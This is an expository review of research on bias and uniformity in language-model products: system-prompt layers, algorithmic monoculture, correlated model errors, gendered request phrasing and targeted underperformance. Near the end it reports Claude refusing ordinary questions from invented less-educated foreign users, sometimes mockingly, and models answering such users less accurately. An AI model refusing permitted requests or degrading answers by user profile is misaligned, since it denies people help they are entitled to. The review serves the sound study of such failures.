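Companies that build on someone else's model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API). Their product sends the model a few settings, such as the temperature, and text that includes the product's system prompt and the user's message. The model then returns an answer. As Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power*, the model maker's instructions take precedence over the product maker's, which take precedence over the user's.

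Each layer could change the champagne toast that the invented user in Lahore received.

| Layer | Who controls it | What could change the toast |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Model maker | Further training could make champagne less likely in every product |
| The model maker's instructions | Model maker | They could ask the model to check where the wedding is |
| API settings | Product maker | A higher temperature would make less common toasts more likely |
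| The product's system prompt | Product maker | It could say that most users live in Pakistan |
| Personal settings and memory | User and product maker | They could supply her city or religion |

Each company normally sees only the instructions it wrote, and users see none of them. Microsoft offers its business customers a suggested system prompt that tells the model to keep its rules confidential. So the woman in Lahore can't tell which layer made her toast mention champagne. The maker of her wedding app could override the assumption with one sentence, but only after noticing it.

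A product can also create differences between users that the model alone wouldn't show. Neumann and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024. They told each model, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or union leaders. The model then described each of the 50 groups, and software scored how negative the descriptions were.

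In five of the six models, descriptions of the same group varied more between users when information about the user was in the system prompt than when the user provided it. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists prop up an economy that exploits workers. When the user said so instead, it wrote neutrally that centrists borrow ideas from left and right.

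Neumann and colleagues attribute this gap to the position of the information, but the wording also differed. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. That extra instruction could explain much of the gap. The experiment still shows that one line from a product maker can change answers a great deal.

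The same applies to a second task, in which the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for a transplant. When the user's group was in the system prompt, five of the six models moved further from the ranking they gave without information about the user. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro reordered the patients and imitated African American speech because the system prompt described the user as Black.

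### Why a more accurate shared system can make decisions worse

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do damage even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

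In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks her first 50% of the time and near the bottom otherwise, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. A shared algorithm does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 12% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

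| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, one its recruiter | 45% with the algorithm, 35% with the recruiter | 80% |
| Both use the algorithm | 36% | 72% |

(The figures ignore the small chance that a recruiter and the algorithm wrongly favour the same person.)

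If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm has a 45% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and a 37.5% chance with its own recruiter. If its rival uses the algorithm, those chances are 36% and 35%. Each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, the chance that one of them hires her is 72%, compared with 75% if both keep their recruiters. This is because a second recruiter might spot her after the first has missed her, but a second firm using the algorithm works from the same list that ranked her too low.

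Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters, however good they are, that both firms would choose and that would leave both worse off. This doesn't happen with every algorithm, since one that nearly always ranked applicants correctly would be worth sharing.

The loss also has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) compares the best possible total quality of the people hired with the total when every firm picks the advice that suits it. The best total is at most twice the second total, however many firms there are. In the example above, the ratio is only 80/72, or about 1.11.

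This limit assumes that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that consistently underrates one group breaks that assumption. The limit then weakens as the bias grows, and disappears when the bias is extreme.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

Total quality can hide what happens to individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of outcome homogenization that compares how many people every system fails with how many it would be if the systems failed people independently:

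homogenization = share of people failed by every system ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × ...)

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Wrong rejections per person | People, if the errors are independent | People, if all three share one system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
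| Three | 1 | 100 |

If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 applicants and their errors are independent, on average one applicant is wrongly rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%). If the employers share a system that makes the same errors for each of them, 100 applicants are rejected by all three, which is 100 times as many. Each employer makes 100 mistakes either way, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference. Sharing also leaves more people with no wrong rejections. The case against sharing assumes that a third rejection hurts more than a first, which is plausible for someone who needs a job.

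The ratio's highest possible value depends on how often the systems fail. If each of the three employers wrongly rejected half of the applicants, the ratio would be only 4 even if they all used the same system. A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the systems share anything, because some cases are hard for any system.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing training data by training simple models on loan and census records. Some sets of models were trained on the same examples, and others on separate examples from the same source. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often, although overall accuracy hardly differed. In the census data, the effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which the ratio of shared failures to those expected if the models failed independently stayed close to 1. Every system can therefore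 fail the same person even if that person doesn't belong to a group that all of them treat badly.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence from commercial products. The study used records from 2020 to 2022 of three companies' systems for each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, naming the emotion on a face and recognising spoken commands. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

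In one set of voice recordings, the three systems got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have got the same recording wrong 2.7% of the time. This actually happened 12.9% of the time, about 5 times as often. In another set, where errors were rare, all three got only 1% of recordings wrong, but that was about 260 times the rate expected from independent errors. Judged by the ratios alone, the second set would look like the bigger problem, even though all three systems failed together far more often in the first.

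When one system improved from one year to the next, it mostly corrected mistakes that at least one competitor had not made. Only 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both competitors had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the mistakes it could have fixed. These items may have been harder. Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling a sample of them, but items that are easy for a person can be hard for software. Human experts can also fail on the same cases. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did.

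Those systems predate today's chatbots, but language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

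Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than chance. But models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. These models make fewer mistakes, but a user who encounters a mistake may find that switching to another accurate model doesn't help.

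### Similar answers to open requests

Most open-ended requests have no wrong answer, so researchers compare models' answers with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Using embeddings, they found that the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

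These scores are high partly because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows whether people's answers would have varied more.

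Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Models from three competing companies thus share a strong default on this request. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this example shows more similarity than most of the others would.

Other defaults differ sharply between competitors. The two image models in Balestri's study defaulted to opposite sexes for "a person". The models in Finkley and colleagues' study also differed widely in how often they made an animal female when they gave it a gender. In those cases, a user who dislikes one product's default could switch to another, if she knew that the products differed.

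### Tests in hiring

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million of these applications, from December 2018 to December 2022.

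Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If the decisions were independent, the overall rejection rate of 41.8% would produce about 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. This comparison is rough because some positions had higher rejection rates than others, but the researchers' baseline accounts for that and was also lower than the observed rates.

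Employers sometimes used the same model, but few people applied to two such employers. More often, applications were linked because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her in many applications. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

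For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections followed almost exactly the pattern expected if each company decided independently. But the researchers had deliberately made the applications equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would lead real employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much sharing a single vendor contributes to employers rejecting the same applicants.

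The pymetrics models weren't language models. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers each used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random, independent rankings would have excluded 0.3%, and a single ranking shared by all the employers would have excluded 75%. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, even though their judgements overlapped. (Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.)

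A newer simulation, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), examined where the overlap comes from. Open models from ten companies chose between pairs of invented applicants, using the base and post-trained versions of each model. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that person less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model had in effect tossed a coin, the figure would have been about 1%.

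Most of the increase came from the post-trained models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. The post-trained models also excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Whether post-training made inequality worse, as Bone and colleagues conclude, depends on the measure. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

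The models also tended to favour women, unlike the two models in Bano and Zowghi's test. A model that writes mostly male characters won't necessarily prefer male applicants, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### When sharing does no harm, and when it helps

Raghavan, who helped develop the theory of monoculture, has since argued that critics overstate its dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not employers share an algorithm, although sharing one changes who those ten are. A shared algorithm could exclude a whole group by ranking all of the group's members last, but separate algorithms can also exclude a group through an unlucky combination of rankings.

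Sharing a model can even help applicants. When Kim and colleagues gave each employer one job to fill, the people who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all the employers used the same model. Sharing also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

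When chatbot products share a model, the main harm is that users lose alternatives. If the wedding apps failed independently, the woman in Lahore could probably find one that worked, but if they all fail her in the same way, she goes without a good toast. The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply here, because a suitable toast for her takes nothing from a user in Ohio, so her going without one adds to the total number of people without a good toast. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't apply either, because it depends on firms competing for the same people.

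On the other hand, a shared system may be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many. Similarly, a model maker can retrain its model to change a default in every product that moves to the new version, but any mistake in the correction would spread to those products too.

Product makers can also change how a shared model behaves. In 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing a large pretrained model didn't always make outcomes more uniform. Classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa failed the same groups more consistently when developers trained only a simple layer on top of it than when they retrained the whole model. In a test with photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers had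 expected.

Such changes make a shared system harder to check, because an average that looks fair can hide unfair versions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. That gap passes the usual American test for discrimination, which requires one group's rate to be at least four-fifths of another's. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

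## How a question's topic and wording change the answer

Two people who ask the same product much the same question can get different answers because they mention different topics and use different wording. A model might infer who is asking from these cues and adapt its answer, or it might respond only to the wording itself. Wording changes answers slightly, but there is little evidence that women get worse answers as a result.

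### The user a model imagines

"What should I know before going on a cruise?" gives no clear sign of who is asking. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions like this one and had them reason about each asker's gender, race, income, location and education, then choose a group for each. The questions covered education, finance, health care, hospitality, media and technology, and the researchers had removed any that contained names, pronouns or cultural references. In the study's example, a model described the person asking the cruise question as a well-off, well-educated White woman from a city, partly because women supposedly plan trips further ahead.

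The main measure is the response rate:

response rate = questions for which the model named a group ÷ all questions

GPT-4.1 Mini guessed the asker's gender for 210 of 212 questions, a response rate of 99%. It guessed a man for 157 and a woman for 53. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 also guessed nearly every time. Panda and colleagues think the right response rate is zero, because the questions contain no evidence about the asker. GPT-5 came close, declining almost every time. Other models were cautious only about some traits. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed gender or race but guessed the asker's education for more than 95% of the questions.

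The guesses leaned heavily toward men, White people, city dwellers and people with high incomes and a good education. Hardly any model guessed that the asker lived in the countryside. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on gender, guessing "female" 82 times and "male" 57 times. The models often gave no reason for "male", or called it a neutral assumption, but justified "female" by citing empathy, caregiving or planning. This resembles what Bailey and colleagues found in web text, where words for women, but not words for men, were tied to particular traits.

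However, the prompt asked for a guess, offered two options per trait and didn't mention "unknown". A forced choice can make a slight lean look extreme, just as always picking the likelier pronoun would make every surgeon in a model's stories a man. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that tests with a fixed set of answers tend to show more gender bias than tests that use the model's probabilities, and that prompts that look like bias tests get different results from prompts that don't. When Panda and colleagues allowed "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most guesses about gender and race disappeared. GPT-5's result is impressive because it declined to guess without being offered that option.

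Because the audit pressed models to guess, it doesn't show that they assume a White man is asking whenever a question is about credit scores. To test whether the guesses affect ordinary answers, Panda and colleagues had three of the models answer each question normally, then again for a man and for a woman. They report that the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For the questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the normal answer's average distance was 0.93 from the men's version and 0.96 from the women's.

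These numbers look more like similarity scores than distances, because on the usual scale for comparing embeddings, a distance of 0.93 would mean that two answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. If they are similarity scores, the normal answer was closer to the version for the *other* gender, though the gap is small either way.

Researchers can also use a linear probe to look inside a model for its assumptions about the user. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information, such as the user's gender, from the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on three small open models, using introductions in which a user either stated a group or gave no information. They then simulated conversations in which the user asked for advice about food, drinks,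 hobbies and similar topics. At several points they inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" (or gender, age or class) and checked the probe's prediction, so even this method steers the model toward the trait being measured.

When the user talked about neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies, the probes kept reading "no information" for OLMo 2 and mostly did so for Llama 3.1. For Gemma 2, the readings became more random as the conversation went on. This is some evidence that a model doesn't always assume a particular kind of user when it has no cues.

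Stereotyped topics strongly affected which group the probes identified. After six rounds on stereotypically Asian topics such as miso soup, Gemma's probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly about the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user whose topics had been stereotypically Asian asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Even when the user stated a gender at the start, Llama's probe identified the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations on topics stereotypically linked to a different gender.

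The topics in that study were deliberately one-sided. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines whether topics stand in for group membership in real conversations. Users would rarely learn from an answer that the model had made an assumption. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered 471 questions that lacked a detail needed to understand them, and only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing detail.

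### The same request in two styles

A model could also treat users differently without inferring anything about who they are. Linguists have reported that women use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), group words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely") than men, though many men also write this way and many women don't. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether phrasing associated with women changes what a chatbot writes for people at work.

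Researchers took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for an email, 200 for a job application and 27 for a resignation letter. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with phrasing associated with women and once with the direct statements, "I" and neutral adjectives that studies associate with men. The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. To compare the replies, they mostly used paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference within pairs is too large to be chance. Pairing helps because a cover letter for a surgeon and an email about a homework grade would differ whatever the phrasing.

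Van Koevering and Field conclude that women-associated phrasing gets shorter, plainer and less formal replies. Their tables support "plainer" and "less formal" reasonably well, but not "shorter". Of the 12 combinations of model and document type, only GPT-4's emails differed significantly in word count, and that difference wasn't significant in a follow-up experiment.

For plainness, they used several measures, including average word length and two standard readability formulas. One of the formulas estimates the American school grade needed to understand a text:

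grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The other formula uses the same two inputs, and longer words usually have more syllables, so the three measures will tend to agree and are closer to one result than to three. For emails and job applications, most models wrote plainer text in reply to women-associated phrasing, although Mistral's job applications hardly differed. The differences for resignation letters were few and weak, as you would expect with only 27 letters.

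Van Koevering and Field report formality only for GPT-4. Their formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives and articles in a text and falls with the share of verbs and pronouns. Emails and job applications scored significantly lower when written in reply to women-associated phrasing. The paper's text also reports a significant difference for resignation letters (p = 0.033), but its table gives p = 0.239, which is not significant.

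The differences are small. The figures below for formality come from the main experiment, and the rest are averages from the follow-up.

| Measure of the reply | Emails, women-associated phrasing | Emails, men-associated phrasing | Job applications, women-associated phrasing | Job applications, men-associated phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Letters per word | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
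| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53 | 51 | 34 | 31 |
| Grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |

By the formula above, adding one word to each sentence would produce a gap of 0.4 in grade level. Few readers would notice that gap in a single letter.

Plainer text isn't always worse, either. A job application at a grade level above 13 is college-level reading, and a busy employer might prefer an easier one. No person judged which replies were better, but the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare the supposed writers of 105 pairs of its own replies. It usually saw no difference in competence (67 ties), but it favoured the reply to the men-associated version 25 times and the other 11 times. On who seemed more powerful, the split was 39 to 34. This hints that the difference might matter to a reader, but the test left out emails and more than half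 of the job applications.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may react differently.

### What else the rewriting changed

The design depends on GPT-4 changing only the style of a request, but GPT-4 sometimes changed the content too. One student asked for help with an email about a homework grade. The men-associated version begins "I need to email my professor", while the women-associated version includes "perhaps guide me on how to write an email to our professor". An assistant might reasonably answer the first with a draft and the second with advice. In the women-associated version of a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter, GPT-4 added that the letter should bring out her passion for the water.

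In 57 of 60 sampled cases, a majority of three raters judged that the rewritten prompt asked for the same thing as the original. But the raters found the women-associated versions less realistic, giving them 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real prompts.

This is probably because GPT-4 exaggerated the style so much. The women-associated requests for emails contained nine hedges on average, and about one tag question for every two requests. The researchers found that only about 5% of full-sentence requests in WildChat contain a hedge, and 0.7% contain a tag question. The experiment may therefore show how models respond to someone who hedges constantly, rather than to someone who hedges occasionally.

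The scores may also reflect the chat around a document, not just the document itself. In the paper's opening example, the direct request gets an email straight away, while the version that begins "Let's compose an email together" gets a friendly offer of help and then a draft. The researchers seem to have scored whole replies. An opening like "I'd be happy to help you" is full of verbs and pronouns, so it would lower the formality score even if the two emails were identical. In that case, the difference in scores wouldn't matter to a user who copied only the email.

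### Is the model just copying the user's tone?

Many people like a chatbot that matches their tone, but this becomes a problem if a casual request leads to a casual letter to a judge. Van Koevering and Field argue that copying can't explain their results. They checked how well each feature of a prompt, such as formality, predicted the same feature of the reply. The best predictor explained 34% of the variation between replies, while formality and the other measures of style each explained at most about 8%.

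Low figures like these don't rule out copying. Most of the variation between replies comes from their subjects, so a small average gap between the two styles accounts for little of it. If two equally large groups of replies differed in average formality by half a standard deviation, group membership would explain only about 6% of the variation in formality. A prompt feature that explains 8% could therefore account for the entire gap. A better test would be whether replies to women-associated and men-associated prompts still differ when the prompts are equally formal.

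Longer email requests also tended to get shorter replies. In the paper's examples, the women-associated versions are longer, so length alone might explain why GPT-4 responded to them with shorter emails.

The researchers also checked whether the replies were plainer because they repeated the user's hedges and adjectives. Emails written in reply to women-associated phrasing did contain more hedges (1.5 on average, against 1.0), but repetition explained only a few of the differences, and those only in part. The replies were about equally polite, even though the women-associated prompts contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the men-associated ones. The models seem to have taken the right level of politeness from the type of document, and could presumably learn to do the same with formality.

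### Names and hidden signals

In the follow-up experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common American man's or woman's name to each request. The names made no significant difference to the length or complexity of the replies, while the differences linked to phrasing mostly remained. If the models were reacting to the user's gender, a cue as obvious as a name should have mattered too. The result fits the small effects Eloundou and colleagues found in ChatGPT, where style differences linked to users' names were typically within a few points of an even split.

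Van Koevering and Field nevertheless suggest that models may use phrasing as a stand-in for gender. Their evidence comes from probes on a small Llama model. One probe identified a prompt's style with an accuracy of 0.988. Another identified whether the sign-off name was a man's or a woman's with an accuracy of 0.717, where guessing would give 0.5. Both probes worked best at the fifth of the model's 28 layers.

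The figure of 0.988 is less remarkable than it looks, because GPT-4 had filled one set of prompts with words like "maybe", so a program that counted such words would probably do well too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this objection on an earlier study, whose probes had predicted users' age, gender, education and class from conversations with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that used only patterns of words and letters, without a language model, did about as well. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, which suggests that part of what it had learned was the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

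A shared layer also doesn't mean that the model links hedging with women, because one layer holds thousands of numbers and can store many unrelated facts. The paper's abstract presents the shared location as a sign of a common mechanism, but its analysis describes the two signals as largely independent. Researchers could test the link by training a probe on names and checking whether it classifies hedged prompts as women's. Without evidence from such a test, the simpler explanation is that the models respond to the words themselves.

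### Women's and men's code

Computer code is easier to judge than letters, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, recruited 59 people with programming experience and had them use a chatbot of their choice to write a function that checks passwords and to repair one that counts valid hashtags. The researchers gave the password task as an audio recording so that participants had to put it into their own words.

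Women's solutions passed the tests 38.5% of the time and men's 43.1%, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The programs were also about equally long, complex and easy to maintain. This is the most direct evidence on what women and men get when they write their own requests, and it shows no clear disadvantage for women. But with only 97 solutions, the study could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage.

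The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent. One table lists 58 solutions by women and 39 by men, and another reverses these numbers. The second must be right, because 15 out of 39 is 38.5% and 25 out of 58 is 43.1%. But even 39 solutions by women is too many for the reported number of participants. If 26.5% of the 59 participants were women, as reported, about 16 women could have submitted at most 32 solutions to the two tasks, unless some submitted more than once.

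Janzen and colleagues then had 11 AI models review every solution and either approve it or request changes. The models approved 70.6% of women's code and 62.9% of men's. Women's code had the higher approval rate for all four providers.

| Provider of the reviewing models | Women's code approved | Men's code approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI | 76.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek | 65.0% | 54.6% |
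| Groq (which hosts Meta's Llama models) | 52.6% | 36.2% |

Only the Groq gap was significant by itself (p = 0.04). The overall gap has a lower p-value, about 0.008, but that calculation treats the 1,067 reviews as independent even though they cover only 97 programs. If one program has a glaring flaw, several reviewers will reject it for the same reason.

Janzen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of women. That seems inconsistent with their published reviewing prompt, which contains the code but not its author's name or gender. The reviewers could only have reacted to something in the code. Perhaps women's programs were slightly clearer in ways the quality measures missed, or perhaps the reviewers preferred a style more common among these women. The reviewers also weren't very good judges, since they approved about two-thirds of the code when only 41% of the programs passed the tests.

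In a separate experiment without human participants, the researchers wrote prompts in a stereotypically masculine or feminine style for five programming puzzles. The pass rates were almost the same, at 54% to 57%. The feminine prompts produced longer code that scored higher for ease of maintenance, while the masculine ones produced code that scored higher on a check of coding conventions. These differences may have come from the instructions in the prompts rather than their gendered style. The feminine prompt included a request for brief comments and words such as "maintainable" and "readable", while the masculine one included a request for code only and words such as "streamlined".

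### How women and men really phrase their requests

Phrasing can lead to unequal treatment only if models give worse answers to some styles, and if women and men use those styles at different rates when they talk to a chatbot. Constructed prompts can test only the first condition. The 427 WildChat requests don't test the second, because Van Koevering and Field didn't compare women's and men's original prompts.

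The paper takes its list of features from linguistic research on other kinds of language. Some of that research is a poor guide to office work. For the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, the paper cites two analyses of film dialogue, which shows how screenwriters think women talk. One of the two analyzes *Birds of Prey*, a film about the comic-book villain Harley Quinn.

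Janzen and colleagues collected 90 real coding conversations, mostly from students and researchers who were advanced non-native speakers of English. They compared the prompts of 13 women with those of 15 men. The women used more hedges, mainly verbs such as "can" and "could", and more personal pronouns, though the pronoun result is significant only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction. "Can you" was the women's most common pair of words. The men gave slightly more direct orders, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.051). Length, spelling and punctuation were similar, and both groups mostly made indirect, personal requests.

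Such differences are too small to reveal much about an individual. The researchers trained a language model to guess a user's gender from a single prompt. It was right for about 62% of prompts from the people in the programming experiment, compared with 58% for always answering "man".

A German study, *Gender Differences in the Use of ChatGPT as Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Mashburn, Weuthen and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable difference between how 17 women and 10 men, all medical students or doctors, questioned GPT-4 about cases of work-related illness. The participants couldn't paste the questions into the chat. The women used "please" and personal pronouns less than the men, contrary to the stereotype, but this could be chance. The women had rated their own knowledge of the field somewhat higher, which the researchers suggest made them more direct. Confidence in a subject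 may affect how people address a chatbot more than gender does.

GPT-4's replies to women and men were equally long, but those to women tended to contain more invented facts. Mashburn and colleagues link this to what the women asked rather than how they phrased it. Only women brought their own ideas into the cases, and they more often asked for all the possible answers and chose one themselves, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. The women's final answers were no less accurate than the men's. Only 15 of the 27 participants finished all three cases, so these findings are tentative.

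These two samples total 55 people, too few to show how women and men in general write to chatbots. If the true difference is small, its effect on the average woman will be tiny. Suppose heavy hedging lowers a letter's grade level by 0.4, as in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, and, to take invented percentages, that women hedge this heavily in 10% of their requests and men in 5%. The average gap between women's and men's letters would be 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02 of a grade. But anyone who always hedges this heavily, woman or man, would get letters written 0.4 of a grade lower.

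## Whether different groups of users are treated unequally

A user's heavy hedging changes a letter only slightly, but users reveal much more about themselves, such as their schooling, their village or their holiday plans. Some products store these details for later chats. Some experiments found that certain users got much less accurate answers, while others found gaps that no individual would notice. Most of these experiments used different methods to give the model information about its user, which explains much of the disagreement.

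### Invented users with less education

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. There were 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Refusals counted as wrong answers.

In one version, the biographies described the same hobbies in very similar language but differed in education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

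| Biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for the educated Iranian and by about four for the less educated American, but by 26 for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies, but with another set it fell by two to three points for less educated users from all three countries tested, including the United States. Llama lost 21 points for the highly educated American, almost as many as for the less educated Iranian, so including any biography in the prompt seems to have lowered its accuracy.

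Across both sets of questions, Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of those from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users. In one, Claude declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs and offered to talk about fishing instead.

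Some replies suggest Claude misunderstood the prompt. When the villager asked about investing, Claude wrote in broken English about how people live "in my village", as if it were playing the man in the biography. The prompt ran the biography and the question together without explaining what the biography was for, so part of the loss may come from role-play that an ordinary chat wouldn't trigger.

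The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge. Even the non-native speaker with a doctorate in astrophysics writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Real users with limited English rarely announce it, and the study doesn't show how models treat someone who just makes a few mistakes.

In a simpler comparison, only the name on a biography changed, from a man's to a woman's. Claude's accuracy on the misconception questions was about two points lower with a woman's name. The paper doesn't report such a gap for the other two models.

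These are all cases of differential treatment, because the models reacted to a cue about the user. The researchers suggest, without having tested either explanation, that the training data may contain prejudice against non-native speakers, and that raters who knew little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes.

### Advice after a real conversation

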